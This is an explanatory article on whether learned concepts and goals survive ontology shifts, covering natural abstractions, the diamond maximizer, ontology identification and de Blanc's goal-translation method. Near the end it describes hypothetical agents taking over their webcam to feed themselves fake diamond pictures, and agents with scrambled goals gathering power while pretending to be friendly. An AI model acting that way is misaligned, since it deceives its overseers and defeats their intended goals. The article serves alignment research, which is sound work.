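# Natural abstractions and ontology shifts: whether a learned concept can survive a change in the model that contains it

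## World models, concepts and what an ontology shift changes

In artificial intelligence research, an ontology is the set of things, properties and variables in an agent's model of the world. A chemist's ontology contains molecules and bonds, while a shopkeeper's contains customers, stock and prices. An ontology shift changes which variables the model uses, rather than what the agent believes about their values. An agent states its goals in terms of its current model, so a goal may lose its meaning when the agent replaces that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. Research on natural abstractions starts from the hope that some concepts reflect the structure of the world closely enough to survive the replacement.

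### Observables and latents

In this literature, a world model is a probability distribution over observables and latents. An observable is a variable that the agent can measure and that both the old and new models make predictions about. A latent is a variable included in a model to explain its observables, which the agent does not observe directly. Intelligence, for example, is a latent that psychologists infer from test scores. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introductory essay on natural abstraction, applies the same description to ordinary objects. A toddler looking at a ball receives light on the retina and perhaps pressure on the fingers, and infers the ball from these. On this view, nearly all the concepts in a working world model are latents, including "ball".

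A die of unknown bias makes a convenient small example, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use it repeatedly. The rolls X₁, X₂ and so on are the observables, and the bias, written Λ, is the latent. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the agent considers only two possibilities and gives them equal odds: a fair die, or a loaded one that shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. The model generates data in two steps. It draws a value of Λ, then draws each roll from the distribution that belongs to that value. Summing over the latent gives the model's predictions about the rolls alone:

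P(x₁, x₂) = Σ P(λ) · P(x₁|λ) · P(x₂|λ), with the sum running over the values λ of the latent.

For a six on the first roll this comes to ½ · 1/6 + ½ · ½ = 1/3.

Another agent need not explain the same rolls with the same latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay on the uses of this theory, describes two hypothetical agents who model the same series of numbers. Alice models them as rolls of a biased die, and Bob models them with a large neural network. The two would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers, yet no part of Bob's network has to look like a die, so an agent's predictions don't determine its ontology. Wentworth and Lorell trace this indeterminacy to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

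### Learning a value and changing the variables

Suppose the first roll is a six. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the loaded die from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second six raises it to 9/10. The agent has learned a good deal about the value of Λ, but its ontology has not changed.

Now suppose there are two dice and someone swaps them at random. R Documentation's *Dishonest casino*, a help page for statistical software, reproduces a textbook version of this case. The casino switches from the fair die to the loaded one with probability 0.05 and back again with probability 0.1. In the long run the loaded die is in play a third of the time, and sixes make up 5/18 of the rolls, or about 28%. An agent that believes in a single die, even one that could have any bias, will settle on a 28% chance of a six for every roll. That is the correct average, but the chance of a six is about 35% immediately after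 another six and about 25% after any other face, because a six is evidence that the loaded die is in play. No single bias produces this pattern, so a better model needs new variables, including one for the die in play at each roll.

"The bias of the die" could then mean either the bias of whichever die is in play or the long-run average over both dice. These were the same number in the old model, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice matters to a gambler who had resolved to leave the table if the die's bias towards six exceeded one in four. The gambler should leave at once if the phrase means the long-run average, but only while the loaded die is in play if it means the current die's bias.

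The distinction between values and variables is relative to the model that an agent has at a given time. An agent that had allowed for two dice from the start would only have updated a probability, and de Blanc notes that one could replace uncertainty about which model is correct with a single larger model. The distinction still matters because no agent of limited size can carry every future ontology in advance. In the cases of conceptual development that the psychologist Susan Carey describes as discontinuous in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), the learner at first lacks the means to state the hypotheses, and so lacks the variables that a Bayesian learning procedure would take as input. A child for whom numbers are only the counting numbers has no probability, high or low, for a claim about what lies between one and two.

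It is harder to tell from the outside whether someone has a different concept or only different beliefs. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, recounts a conversation between a colleague and her four-year-old son, who readily agreed that pigeons have baby pigeons and dogs have baby dogs. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures, which have to look after them. Carey takes this as a sign that the boy's concept of a baby differs from an adult's, but grants that he may only have different beliefs about worms. Deciding between these readings requires looking at the role a concept plays across many inferences.

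*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might represent the world, draws a related distinction between ontic and ontological shifts. Coming to believe that a particular dog, Fido, exists is an ontic shift. An ontological shift would be concluding that there are no such things as dogs, or radically revising what sort of thing a dog is.

### Refined, split, merged and dropped concepts

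A concept can change in several ways when the model containing it changes, and the kind of change affects how much of the old concept an agent can recover. The mildest kind is refinement. A two-year-old who learns to tell collies from poodles gains new concepts but can still use "dog" as before, and earlier beliefs about dogs need no translation.

A split is more disruptive, because the parent concept disappears. Carey's main example is heat and temperature. The seventeenth-century experimenters of the Academy of Florence, the first group to study thermal phenomena systematically, worked with one quantity, "degree of heat". In some of their writings it corresponds to what we call temperature and in others to an amount of heat. These are different sorts of magnitude. When a cup of water at 80 °F is poured into a cup at 100 °F, the amounts of heat add up, but the temperature comes to 90 °F.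 Carey and Marianne Wiser found that the experimenters neither measured the two quantities separately nor studied the relation between them, as Joseph Black later did. This is evidence against the possibility that they had both concepts and wrongly believed the quantities to be perfectly correlated. No thermal theory after Black uses the undivided concept.

Concepts also merge. Aristotle distinguished natural from violent motion, but later physics treats the two as one. According to Carey, young children think of objects, liquids and air as quite different kinds of thing, and later group them together as matter.

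Finally, a new theory may not include an old concept at all. Phlogiston was the "principle" that burning bodies supposedly gave off, and modern chemistry has no variable for it. A modern reader can still work out that the "dephlogisticated air" Joseph Priestley described how to produce was oxygen, or air enriched with oxygen. But the reader has to substitute different modern terms in different sentences, and the result loses Priestley's point that all dephlogisticated substances had an essential property in common. Identifying what an old term referred to on a given occasion is therefore not enough to recover the concept.

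Actual scientific changes tend to combine these types. Carey argues that splits like the one between heat and temperature always occur alongside mergers, since people learn a theory's concepts together and understand each partly through the others. Some changes fit none of the four descriptions neatly. Weight, for instance, was a simple property of a body before Newton and became a relation afterwards.

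### Entropy, conditional entropy, independence and divergence

Theorems in this field use a few standard measures of information to express whether an agent can recover an old concept from a new model. The single-die model above, with equal odds on a fair and a loaded die, gives a value for each measure.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state the value of a variable, given an efficient code. The idea comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and the formula is

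H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A roll of the fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A roll of the loaded die has 2.16 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess.

Conditional entropy is the average number of bits still needed to state Y once X is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y|x).

Stating which die is in use takes 1 bit before any roll, 0.91 bits on average after one roll, and less than 0.002 bits on average after a hundred. When H(Y|X) is exactly zero, X determines Y, which is what it means for one model's latent to be "a function of" another's.

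Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does nothing to improve predictions of the other:

P(x₁, x₂|λ) = P(x₁|λ) · P(x₂|λ).

Two rolls of the die satisfy this condition because the latent accounts for all of the dependence between them. If the die is loaded, the chance of two sixes is ½ · ½ = 1/4. If we don't know whether the die is loaded, the rolls are not independent. The chance of two sixes is 5/36, or 0.139, while multiplying the separate chances gives only 1/9, or 0.111.

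The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution Q serves as a stand-in for the true distribution P. It is the average number of extra bits one pays for using a code designed for Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence is 0.42 bits a roll when the loaded die is treated as fair and 0.35 bits when a fair die is treated as loaded, so the measure is not symmetric. Wentworth and Lorell use it to measure how nearly a condition holds, by comparing the actual distribution with the one the condition would imply. For two rolls of the unknown die, the divergence from independence is about 0.011 bits, and it falls to zero once the die is known. Conditional entropy is a special case of KL divergence, so their theorems can add different kinds of error in the same unit.

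### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different learners in the same world come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, and that these are mostly the concepts people use. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed it and set out a program for testing it in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). The proposed reason is that only a small summary of any system, such as the rotation angle of a gear, predictably affects things far away, so any learner with limited capacity has reason to track the summary and ignore the rest. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, separates the claim that learners converge from the claim that a particular mathematics of shared information describes what they converge on. This distinction is useful because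 either claim could be false while the other is true. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems on "natural latents" address the narrower question of when one model's latent is guaranteed to be computable from another's.

Changes in human concepts seem to count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, host Daniel Filan gave the example of whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth replied that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that whales lie near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. They are closer to fish in body shape but closer to mammals in ancestry and metabolism. If that is right, the fish cluster persisted and only the classification of whales changed. This is plausible for whales, but it does not obviously extend to phlogiston, because no cluster remains for that word to name.

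This question matters in practice for interpretability research, because much of that research's value lies in matching something inside a network to something in the world that people also have a concept for. Such a match lasts only as long as the network's ontology does. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that a system might develop new conceptual structures that suddenly break a previously working translator. The essay argues that most of these failures would probably occur in theoretical subjects, since physics has replaced its basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, while our representation of dogs has not changed much.

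Steering a network toward human goals is hard because those goals concern things like friends and trees, which people cared about long before anyone had heard of the quantum fields that make them up. A system meant to act on these goals needs an internal counterpart of "friend" or "tree" that keeps referring to the same things as the system learns. Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* pointed to image networks in which a single neuron, or a simple direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees. It gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a similarly simple representation of human values. Finding such a representation would solve the problem for only one system. Its successors might organize the world differently, so the essay lists a way to carry the representation over to new systems as something researchers would still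 need.

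## Why robustness to ontology shifts looks paradoxical

A goal about trees needs a concept of a tree that still works in models nobody has yet imagined. Five plausible premises suggest that this is impossible:

1. A concept gets its content from its place in a model, that is, from its connections to the model's other variables.
2. An ontology shift replaces the model, and the new variables can be anything that predicts the observations well.
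3. Nothing in the new model is therefore the old concept, so the agent has to choose a successor for it.
4. A rule for choosing the successor has to use the vocabulary of some ontology. The old ontology has no words for the new variables, the new one has no words for the old concept, and a third ontology that covered both could itself be replaced.
5. The designer has to settle the concept before anyone knows the new ontology.

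It seems to follow that nobody can write a rule in advance that will find the right successor.

Premise 1 is a form of holism, which Quine defended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that an observation counts for or against a theoretical claim only if one takes other parts of the theory for granted. If the meaning of a claim consists in the experiences that would confirm it, a claim by itself has no definite meaning. Changing enough of the surrounding theory may then change what the claim is about.

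Quine regarded some of these questions as verbal. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), he imagines that quantum mechanics might force physicists to exchange the ordinary notion of existence for a related one. He considers it a matter of terminology whether they would then have learned something new about existence or outgrown the notion and reused the word. An agent with a goal has to answer such questions, because the answers may decide what it does. The gambler at the dishonest casino, for example, could not know when to leave without choosing between two meanings of "bias".

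Choosing the most useful successor ontology is circular, because an agent judges usefulness by its goals and states those goals in an ontology. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes this circle and holds that there is a fact about how good a concept is, but only relative to a goal. Before synthetic dyes, for example, people needed fewer color words. The essay proposes building each ontology on the previous one, one step at a time. Small steps make each choice easier, but nothing guarantees that a long series of them will preserve the original goal.

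### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an online reference article on AI alignment, works through the best-known example. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The example also assumes that the program has vast computing power and no rivals, which removes most other complications.

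Two difficulties remain, and either can arise without the other. The designers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, because physics may not yet have discovered it. Arbital calls this "unknown substrate". The designers might also understand diamond perfectly but be unable to find it in the agent's model, which Arbital calls "unknown representation".

The problem of the unknown map can be seen in isolation in AIXI-tl, a variant of a mathematical idealization of intelligence. This agent considers every program that is shorter than some length *l* and runs in less than some time *t*, and it favors the programs that have best predicted its sensory input. If the agent has a webcam, its designers know that a program's output is a forecast of the webcam's data, but they have no general way to interpret the rest of the program, even with a complete and correct theory of physics. The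 program might model every atom in the room in a format that nobody can read. It might even predict well by simulating a civilization whose members work out the next bit, in which case the designers would have to look for diamond in the thoughts of simulated people.

A second imaginary agent, AIXI-atomic, has a model of the world that its designers can read. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so they allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Each atom in a hypothesis has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent's utility function, which scores possible outcomes, counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Graphite scores zero because each of its carbon atoms is bound to only three others.

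The agent then sees the results of experiments on atomic nuclei. The sensible response would be to redefine a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a formula for it. AIXI-atomic cannot do it, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. Its simplest remaining explanation is that the universe is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer. It would behave exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms.

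An agent that could rebind its goal would still face a choice that physics does not settle. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition did not distinguish between them, so it does not determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much those facts matter. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its original model described them as things made of carbon atoms, it might have trouble finding them in a new model based on quantum fields.

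Realistic agents would probably face the problem of the unknown map first. Such an agent would use a model with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and a utility function tied to the old representation would then fail.

A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem arises only because of the example chosen. On this view, diamond is so easy to define that designers are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees won't work for more complicated goals. An agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could rely on the same learning process after its model of physics changed. This is a good argument against writing definitions by hand, but designers would still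 need some reason to expect the learning process to arrive at the same referent in the new model.

### Same predictions, different structure

Premise 2 allows the new model's variables to be almost anything. The underdetermination of theory by evidence supports this premise. *Underdetermination in Science* gives the everyday example of an open balcony door, which someone may have forgotten to close or the wind may have blown open. Further evidence can usually settle a case like that, but Quine's arguments concern models that would agree on all possible evidence.

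One of them uses what he calls a proxy function, a rule *f* that pairs every object in a theory with exactly one other object. He then reinterprets every predicate that was true of an object *x* as true of *f*(*x*). If *f* pairs each body with the rest of the universe, "Tabitha", once the name of a cat, now names everything except the cat, and "is bristling" applies to the surroundings of any bristling thing. "Tabitha is bristling" is still true on exactly the same occasions. Every other sentence also keeps its wording, its truth value and its connection to observation, although the theory is now about entirely different objects.

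A proxy function barely hinders translation, because the function itself serves as a dictionary. Anyone who can identify the universe minus the cat can identify the cat, and Quine thinks we can hardly call the two versions different theories. He takes a harder case from Henri Poincaré. One theory describes an infinite space in which rigid bodies keep their size as they move. Another describes a finite, spherical space in which all bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from the center. No observation could distinguish the two theories, but the infinite theory has nothing that corresponds to the finite theory's term "center of space". An agent that wanted to travel to the center of space would have no destination if it switched to the infinite theory.

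Some philosophers reply that apparent rivals of this kind are one theory in two formulations. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, discuss an argument, adapted from the philosopher John Norton, that this reply can always be presumed appropriate. If someone can prove in a short article that two theories make the same predictions, the argument goes, the theories are probably close enough in structure to be variants of each other. Two large neural networks, however, may agree on every test anyone has run without any short proof that they must agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared structure.

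Quine's discussion also bears on premise 4 and its third ontology. The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested to him that one could count both rival theories as true by stating them in a larger, neutral language. This language would contain the terms of both theories, and its variables would range over the objects of both. Quine wavered between this proposal and a "sectarian" position, on which one treats the other theory's alien terms as meaningless while using one's own theory. For an agent with a goal, the larger language would include terms for the old concept and every candidate successor, but it would not specify which candidate should replace the old concept.

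Observation sentences are ones that competent speakers accept or reject on the spot, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit". They remain tied to the same sensory stimulation throughout these reinterpretations, even if the word "rabbit" comes to refer to the universe minus a rabbit. The old and new models therefore share this link, but it belongs to whole sentences and doesn't fix what the individual words refer to. Even this link is not always clear. Quine mentions a speaker who has always been confident about "That's a swan" and hesitates on meeting a black one.

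### The learner's paradox

If old and new concepts are as separate as premise 3 implies, it is hard to see how anyone could learn the new ones starting from the old. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, give the general form of this old puzzle: when we try to describe how a person could learn something, we find that the person must already have known it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most influential modern version of the paradox. He held that all learning consists of confirming hypotheses, so learning a concept means confirming a hypothesis about what it means. The learner must be able to represent that hypothesis before testing it, which requires either the concept itself or a definition of it in terms of concepts the learner already has. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a radically new concept, one that they can't define using the concepts they have.

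*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) extends the same point to statistical learning. Bayesian updating moves probability among hypotheses the modeler specified beforehand and never adds a new one. Training a neural network likewise selects among weight settings that the network's design already allows. The paper compares Fodor's claim to the fact that no program written in Python enables Python to express something it could not express before.

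Fodor's conclusion would weaken the case against stable concepts. If every concept an agent can learn is a combination of concepts it began with, then the old ontology can describe its successor, contrary to premise 4. But the existence of such a description doesn't help much. AIXI-tl's list of programs includes every model it will ever adopt from the beginning, and its designers still have no way to find diamond in any of them.

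Most replies to Fodor reject his account of learning. Carey argues that a learner can first pick up a group of words and the relations among them, then find meanings for the words. Clatterbuck and Gentry illustrate the idea with the philosopher Ned Block's account of his first physics course. A student who meets "force equals mass times acceleration" may have only a vague idea of mass, perhaps as the space an object takes up. But the equation constrains what mass can mean. For instance, if the force stays the same and the mass increases, the acceleration must fall. The student can revise the vague idea until it fits, and may arrive at mass as resistance to acceleration. The philosopher Georges Rey objects that this is circular, because a learner must already be able to represent a pattern of relations in order to fit an idea to it.

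Quine's own answer was that people are born with a sense of similarity. A child who hears "yellow" applied to a banana generalizes to things that look similar, without first defining what yellow things share. Clatterbuck and Gentry accept this for simple perceptual concepts but doubt that it can account for abstract ones, because an innate sense of similarity limits the learner to concepts that form neat regions in an existing space of appearances. They propose learning processes that transform the space.

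Rule and Piantadosi argue instead that a mind that can in principle carry out any computation has no expressive power left to gain, so learning doesn't need to supply more. But because people have limited time and memory, building new concepts out of old ones changes what they can think in practice. This seems the most useful reply for ontology shifts, because it places the difficulty in the time and memory needed to find and use a description. A new model might be able to express an old concept, but only with a description so long that the concept is lost for practical purposes.

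### The argument against automated ontology identification

Some alignment researchers have argued that a method that reliably located human concepts in unfamiliar models would have implausible powers if it came with a safety guarantee. Such a method would show that this apparent paradox contains a mistake. The argument starts from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. A diamond sits in a vault full of automatic machinery. An AI system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's sensors will record under any plan for operating the machinery. People want to know whether the diamond will actually be there at the end, so they look for a "reporter", a simple function that takes the predictor's internal computation as input and outputs yes or no.

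People can answer the question with certainty in some easy cases, and they use only these to find the reporter. The argument defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that meets two requirements whenever the predictor's computation contains the necessary information:

- Safety: the reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- Generalization: the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

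Because of the safety requirement, a yes outside the easy set must be correct, so people can add that case to the easy set and repeat the procedure with a new predictor. They keep all the reporters and accept a yes from any of them. This combination gives no false yes as long as none of its members does. If the diamond would survive 300 out of 1,000 possible plans and people can recognize 50 of these at the start, finding the other 250 takes at most 250 rounds.

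This depends on always being able to find another predictor that computes something useful. The researchers also did not prove that the process converges in general. A method that gained one case per round might never finish if the number of cases were unlimited. They found no formal contradiction in the result, but they have an informal objection about where the reporters' knowledge would come from.

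If a surgical robot turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Rotating either the dog or the diamond would be harmless. The researchers argue that to extend "healthy dog" and "the diamond is in the vault" correctly to such cases, a method would need information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds. Yet the training data contained only factual questions with clear answers. The method also could not stop before it reached strange cases, because recognizing that a case is strange in a way that matters would require the same information.

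One commenter objected that a concept doesn't need an answer for every case. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter can answer "ambiguous". A planner that accepts only a clear yes would then steer toward futures in which the diamond is unambiguously safe, and would never have to settle the borderline cases. Another commenter argued that some cases plainly do not go too far, including at least the logical consequences of the training examples, and that the process could stop there.

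A third reply is that the argument is initially restricted to cases in which the question has an objective answer, but its surprising conclusion comes from cases in which the question's meaning depends on human purposes. If the restriction excludes those cases, the method does not have to work for them. If the restriction allows them, the assumption that one can always find another useful predictor was doubtful from the start, so it is no surprise that an implausible conclusion follows.

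The third reply defeats the argument as a proof of impossibility, but the dog example still shows that leaving ambiguous cases undecided is harder than it sounds. An owner who has never heard of molecular handedness would see nothing ambiguous about a lively, normal-looking dog, so a safe reporter would have to notice a problem that its users could not describe. A rule against mirror images would cover only the exception that someone had already thought of.

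### Sensory goals and permanent ontologies

A designer could avoid translation by stating the agent's goal in terms of its sensory input. Every model the agent adopts will predict that input, so the goal will always have a meaning. But people rarely want sensations for their own sake. In Arbital's example, an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can take control of its webcam and show itself pictures without making any diamonds. Adding sensors would make the deception harder, but the goal would still be about what the sensors detect.

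The designer could instead ask for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. That goal is about the world again, and the agent can pursue it only with a model in which someone can identify causes, so the designer again needs the unknown map. Arbital also describes a stranger risk, that a very capable agent might come to believe distant superintelligences are simulating agents like itself, and those superintelligences could then make themselves the most probable cause of its pictures. Even the format of the input may change. If the agent gets a better camera, something has to determine which new signals correspond to the old ones.

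The opposite strategy is never to let the agent abandon its first ontology. AIXI-atomic is such an agent. If an agent of this kind can represent enough hypotheses, it will reconstruct the new physics inside the old ontology, as AIXI-atomic does with its giant computer. If it cannot, its predictions will get worse. In both cases its utility function still applies but loses its connection to what the designers meant. A permanent ontology would be safe only if it were the right one, which is hard to guarantee when physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

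*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on whether intelligent systems can keep arbitrary goals, argues that keeping an old concept also creates extra work. An agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and an everyday notion of bent wire. Competitors with goals closer to their own models would avoid this work and might win. The essay does not measure the extra work, and it concedes that an agent that defeated its rivals early could escape the competition. The work might be trivial if the concept is easy to compute from the new model and prohibitive if it is not.

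People seem to follow a milder version of this strategy by keeping old concepts as one level of a larger model. Physics students who learn that quantum fields make up everything still care about their friends. Other changes are harder to absorb. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith have become obsolete or even meaningless. A natural explanation is that the students' new model still contains something that behaves like a friend, while the former believer's contains nothing that behaves like God. To use this explanation, we would need a test for whether a new model contains such a counterpart.

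### Which premise to reject

Whether a concept can survive an ontology shift matters greatly for AI alignment. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a pessimistic view in which AI systems' ontologies become more alien as the systems become more powerful. On that view, technical approaches to alignment fail unless some objective is natural enough to survive translation into the system's ontology.

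The main attempts to resolve the paradox do without different premises. De Blanc's method of translating goals does without premise 4, since it compares how two models behave and needs no vocabulary specific to either. Wentworth and Lorell reject premise 1, because their theorems characterize a concept by its relation to observables that both models share.

The natural abstraction hypothesis contradicts premise 2 as a claim about actual learners. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to split a description of the world into conceptual parts, contradicts it for models that are organized well enough. According to *Research Directions in Condensation: Varieties of Objectivity*, the parts of two such models should approximately determine one another. Premise 3 depends on premises 1 and 2, so it is unsupported if either is false.

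## Translating an old goal by matching two models

Once the agent has a new model, De Blanc's method compares how the old and new models behave. If a state in the new model responds to actions and produces observations much as some old state did, the agent can value the new state as it valued the old one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intended it as a starting point, but it is precise enough to run on a computer.

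### How the matching works

The method applies to finite-state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces an observation. For each action *x*, a transition matrix Tˣ holds the probability of each move between states. The matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models must have the same possible actions and observations.

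The agent's utility function U gives a number to each old state. To extend it, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it may divide a new state among several old states, with weights that add up to one. The translated utility of a new state *j* is the weighted average of the old utilities:

(U∘φ)(j) = Σ φ(i|j) · U(i), with the sum running over the old states i.

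De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have identical structures, φ should pair their states exactly, and if the structures are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality. They may not be, since models with very different structures can predict the same observations.

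The search also involves a second map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. Together, the two maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model by using the old one, the agent translates its current state with φ, applies the action in the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also agree about observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀. The best pair of maps minimizes the total mismatch:

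Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the sum of the KL divergences between the matrices' corresponding columns, with one column for each state. The two observation terms follow de Blanc's prose because his printed formula has an extra factor in each term that makes the matrix sizes incompatible.

The goal does not appear in this total, so φ would be the same whatever goal the agent had. This means φ may blur a distinction that a particular goal depends on.

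### The corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end, though one could make a strained argument for the cell before it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

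He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that reduce the mismatch. The best of ten runs produced this φ, with cells numbered from the left:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
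| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matching divides the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells and pairs every other new cell with a single old one. The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

This goal was easy to translate because the right end has a distinct observation in both models, so a map that sent it anywhere else would get the observations wrong. The agent could have stated the goal in terms of that observation and needed no map.

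The cells between the ends all look alike, and only the agent's movements distinguish them. The goal of standing one cell from the right end, which de Blanc did not try, is therefore a harder test. Its old utilities are (0, 0, 1, 0), and φ turns them into (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), giving the fourth cell full utility and the middle cell about half.

The half marks arise because the old third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits the fourth cell and the second fits the middle cell. Nothing in the old model favors either description, just as nothing in the gambler's model favored one meaning of "bias".

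The 0.496 measures how well the middle cell stands in for the old third cell when one model simulates the other. It is not a probability that reflects the agent's ignorance, since it stays the same even when the agent knows exactly where it is and how the corridor works. The vagueness does not matter if the agent can walk freely, because it will go to the fourth cell. But if the agent has to gamble, it would choose a guaranteed place in the middle cell over a 40% chance of the fourth cell and a 60% chance of an end, although nothing in the original goal supports that preference.

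De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the end cells, and each of the old model's two middle cells returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. But the new model's middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is worse than picking one of the three inner cells at random. Simulating movement from that cell with the old model, using the two maps, also works poorly. An agent that steps right from there always arrives at the fourth cell, but the simulation gives this outcome a 36% chance and gives the right end about 50%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because the old model has only four states to represent the new model's five.

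### Limits of matching by behavior

Hill-climbing can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. De Blanc's program found several such local optima in a problem with nine states in total, and he says the method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous.

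A better search algorithm would not help when the models' structure is symmetrical. Suppose that in both models one action flips a hidden switch whose position no sensor detects. A map that exchanges "on" and "off" scores exactly the same as one that preserves them, because the flip works the same way in both directions. A goal of keeping the switch on could then become a goal of keeping it off. Quine's proxy functions similarly reassign objects while leaving every observation unchanged.

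With this method, designers also can't tell how well a goal translates until they have the new model. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on, but this would cover only the models in that family. Wentworth and Lorell instead look for conditions under which an agent can know in advance that a translation exists.

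To connect a goal to a learned model, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead proposes that the designer write specifications of the relevant objects and the agent search the model for whatever matches them. This avoids comparing two entire models, but the specifications have to pick out the right objects in an ontology the designer has not seen.

### How dangerous a bad translation would be

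Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, has classified ontological crises by what happens when a method like de Blanc's fails. In his example, an agent that maximizes pleasure over time discovers relativity and learns that the passage of time depends on motion. The agent might then accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

In Armstrong's classification, more damage to the goal does not always mean more danger. An agent that could no longer understand the world at all would pose no danger, but this is very unlikely, since its own observations and reasoning led it to the new model. The danger is also low if the crisis scrambles the utility function so thoroughly that no action affects its value, because Armstrong expects such an agent to do nothing. A scrambled goal that the agent can still pursue is very dangerous because the agent would have reason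 to gather power and pretend to be friendly, though its aims might be bizarre enough for people to notice. Armstrong thinks the worst case is a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change. A little noise is still dangerous, but some safety measures built into the goal might survive.

Commenters disputed the low rating for agents that cannot affect their utility. One argued that an agent whose goal was very hard to influence would gather resources in case it found a way. Armstrong replied that he meant impossible, not merely difficult. Another commenter warned that parts of the system, such as a program that manages its memory, might continue to act coherently after the main goal had stopped directing them. This objection seems right, since designers would have to build in a harmless shutdown.

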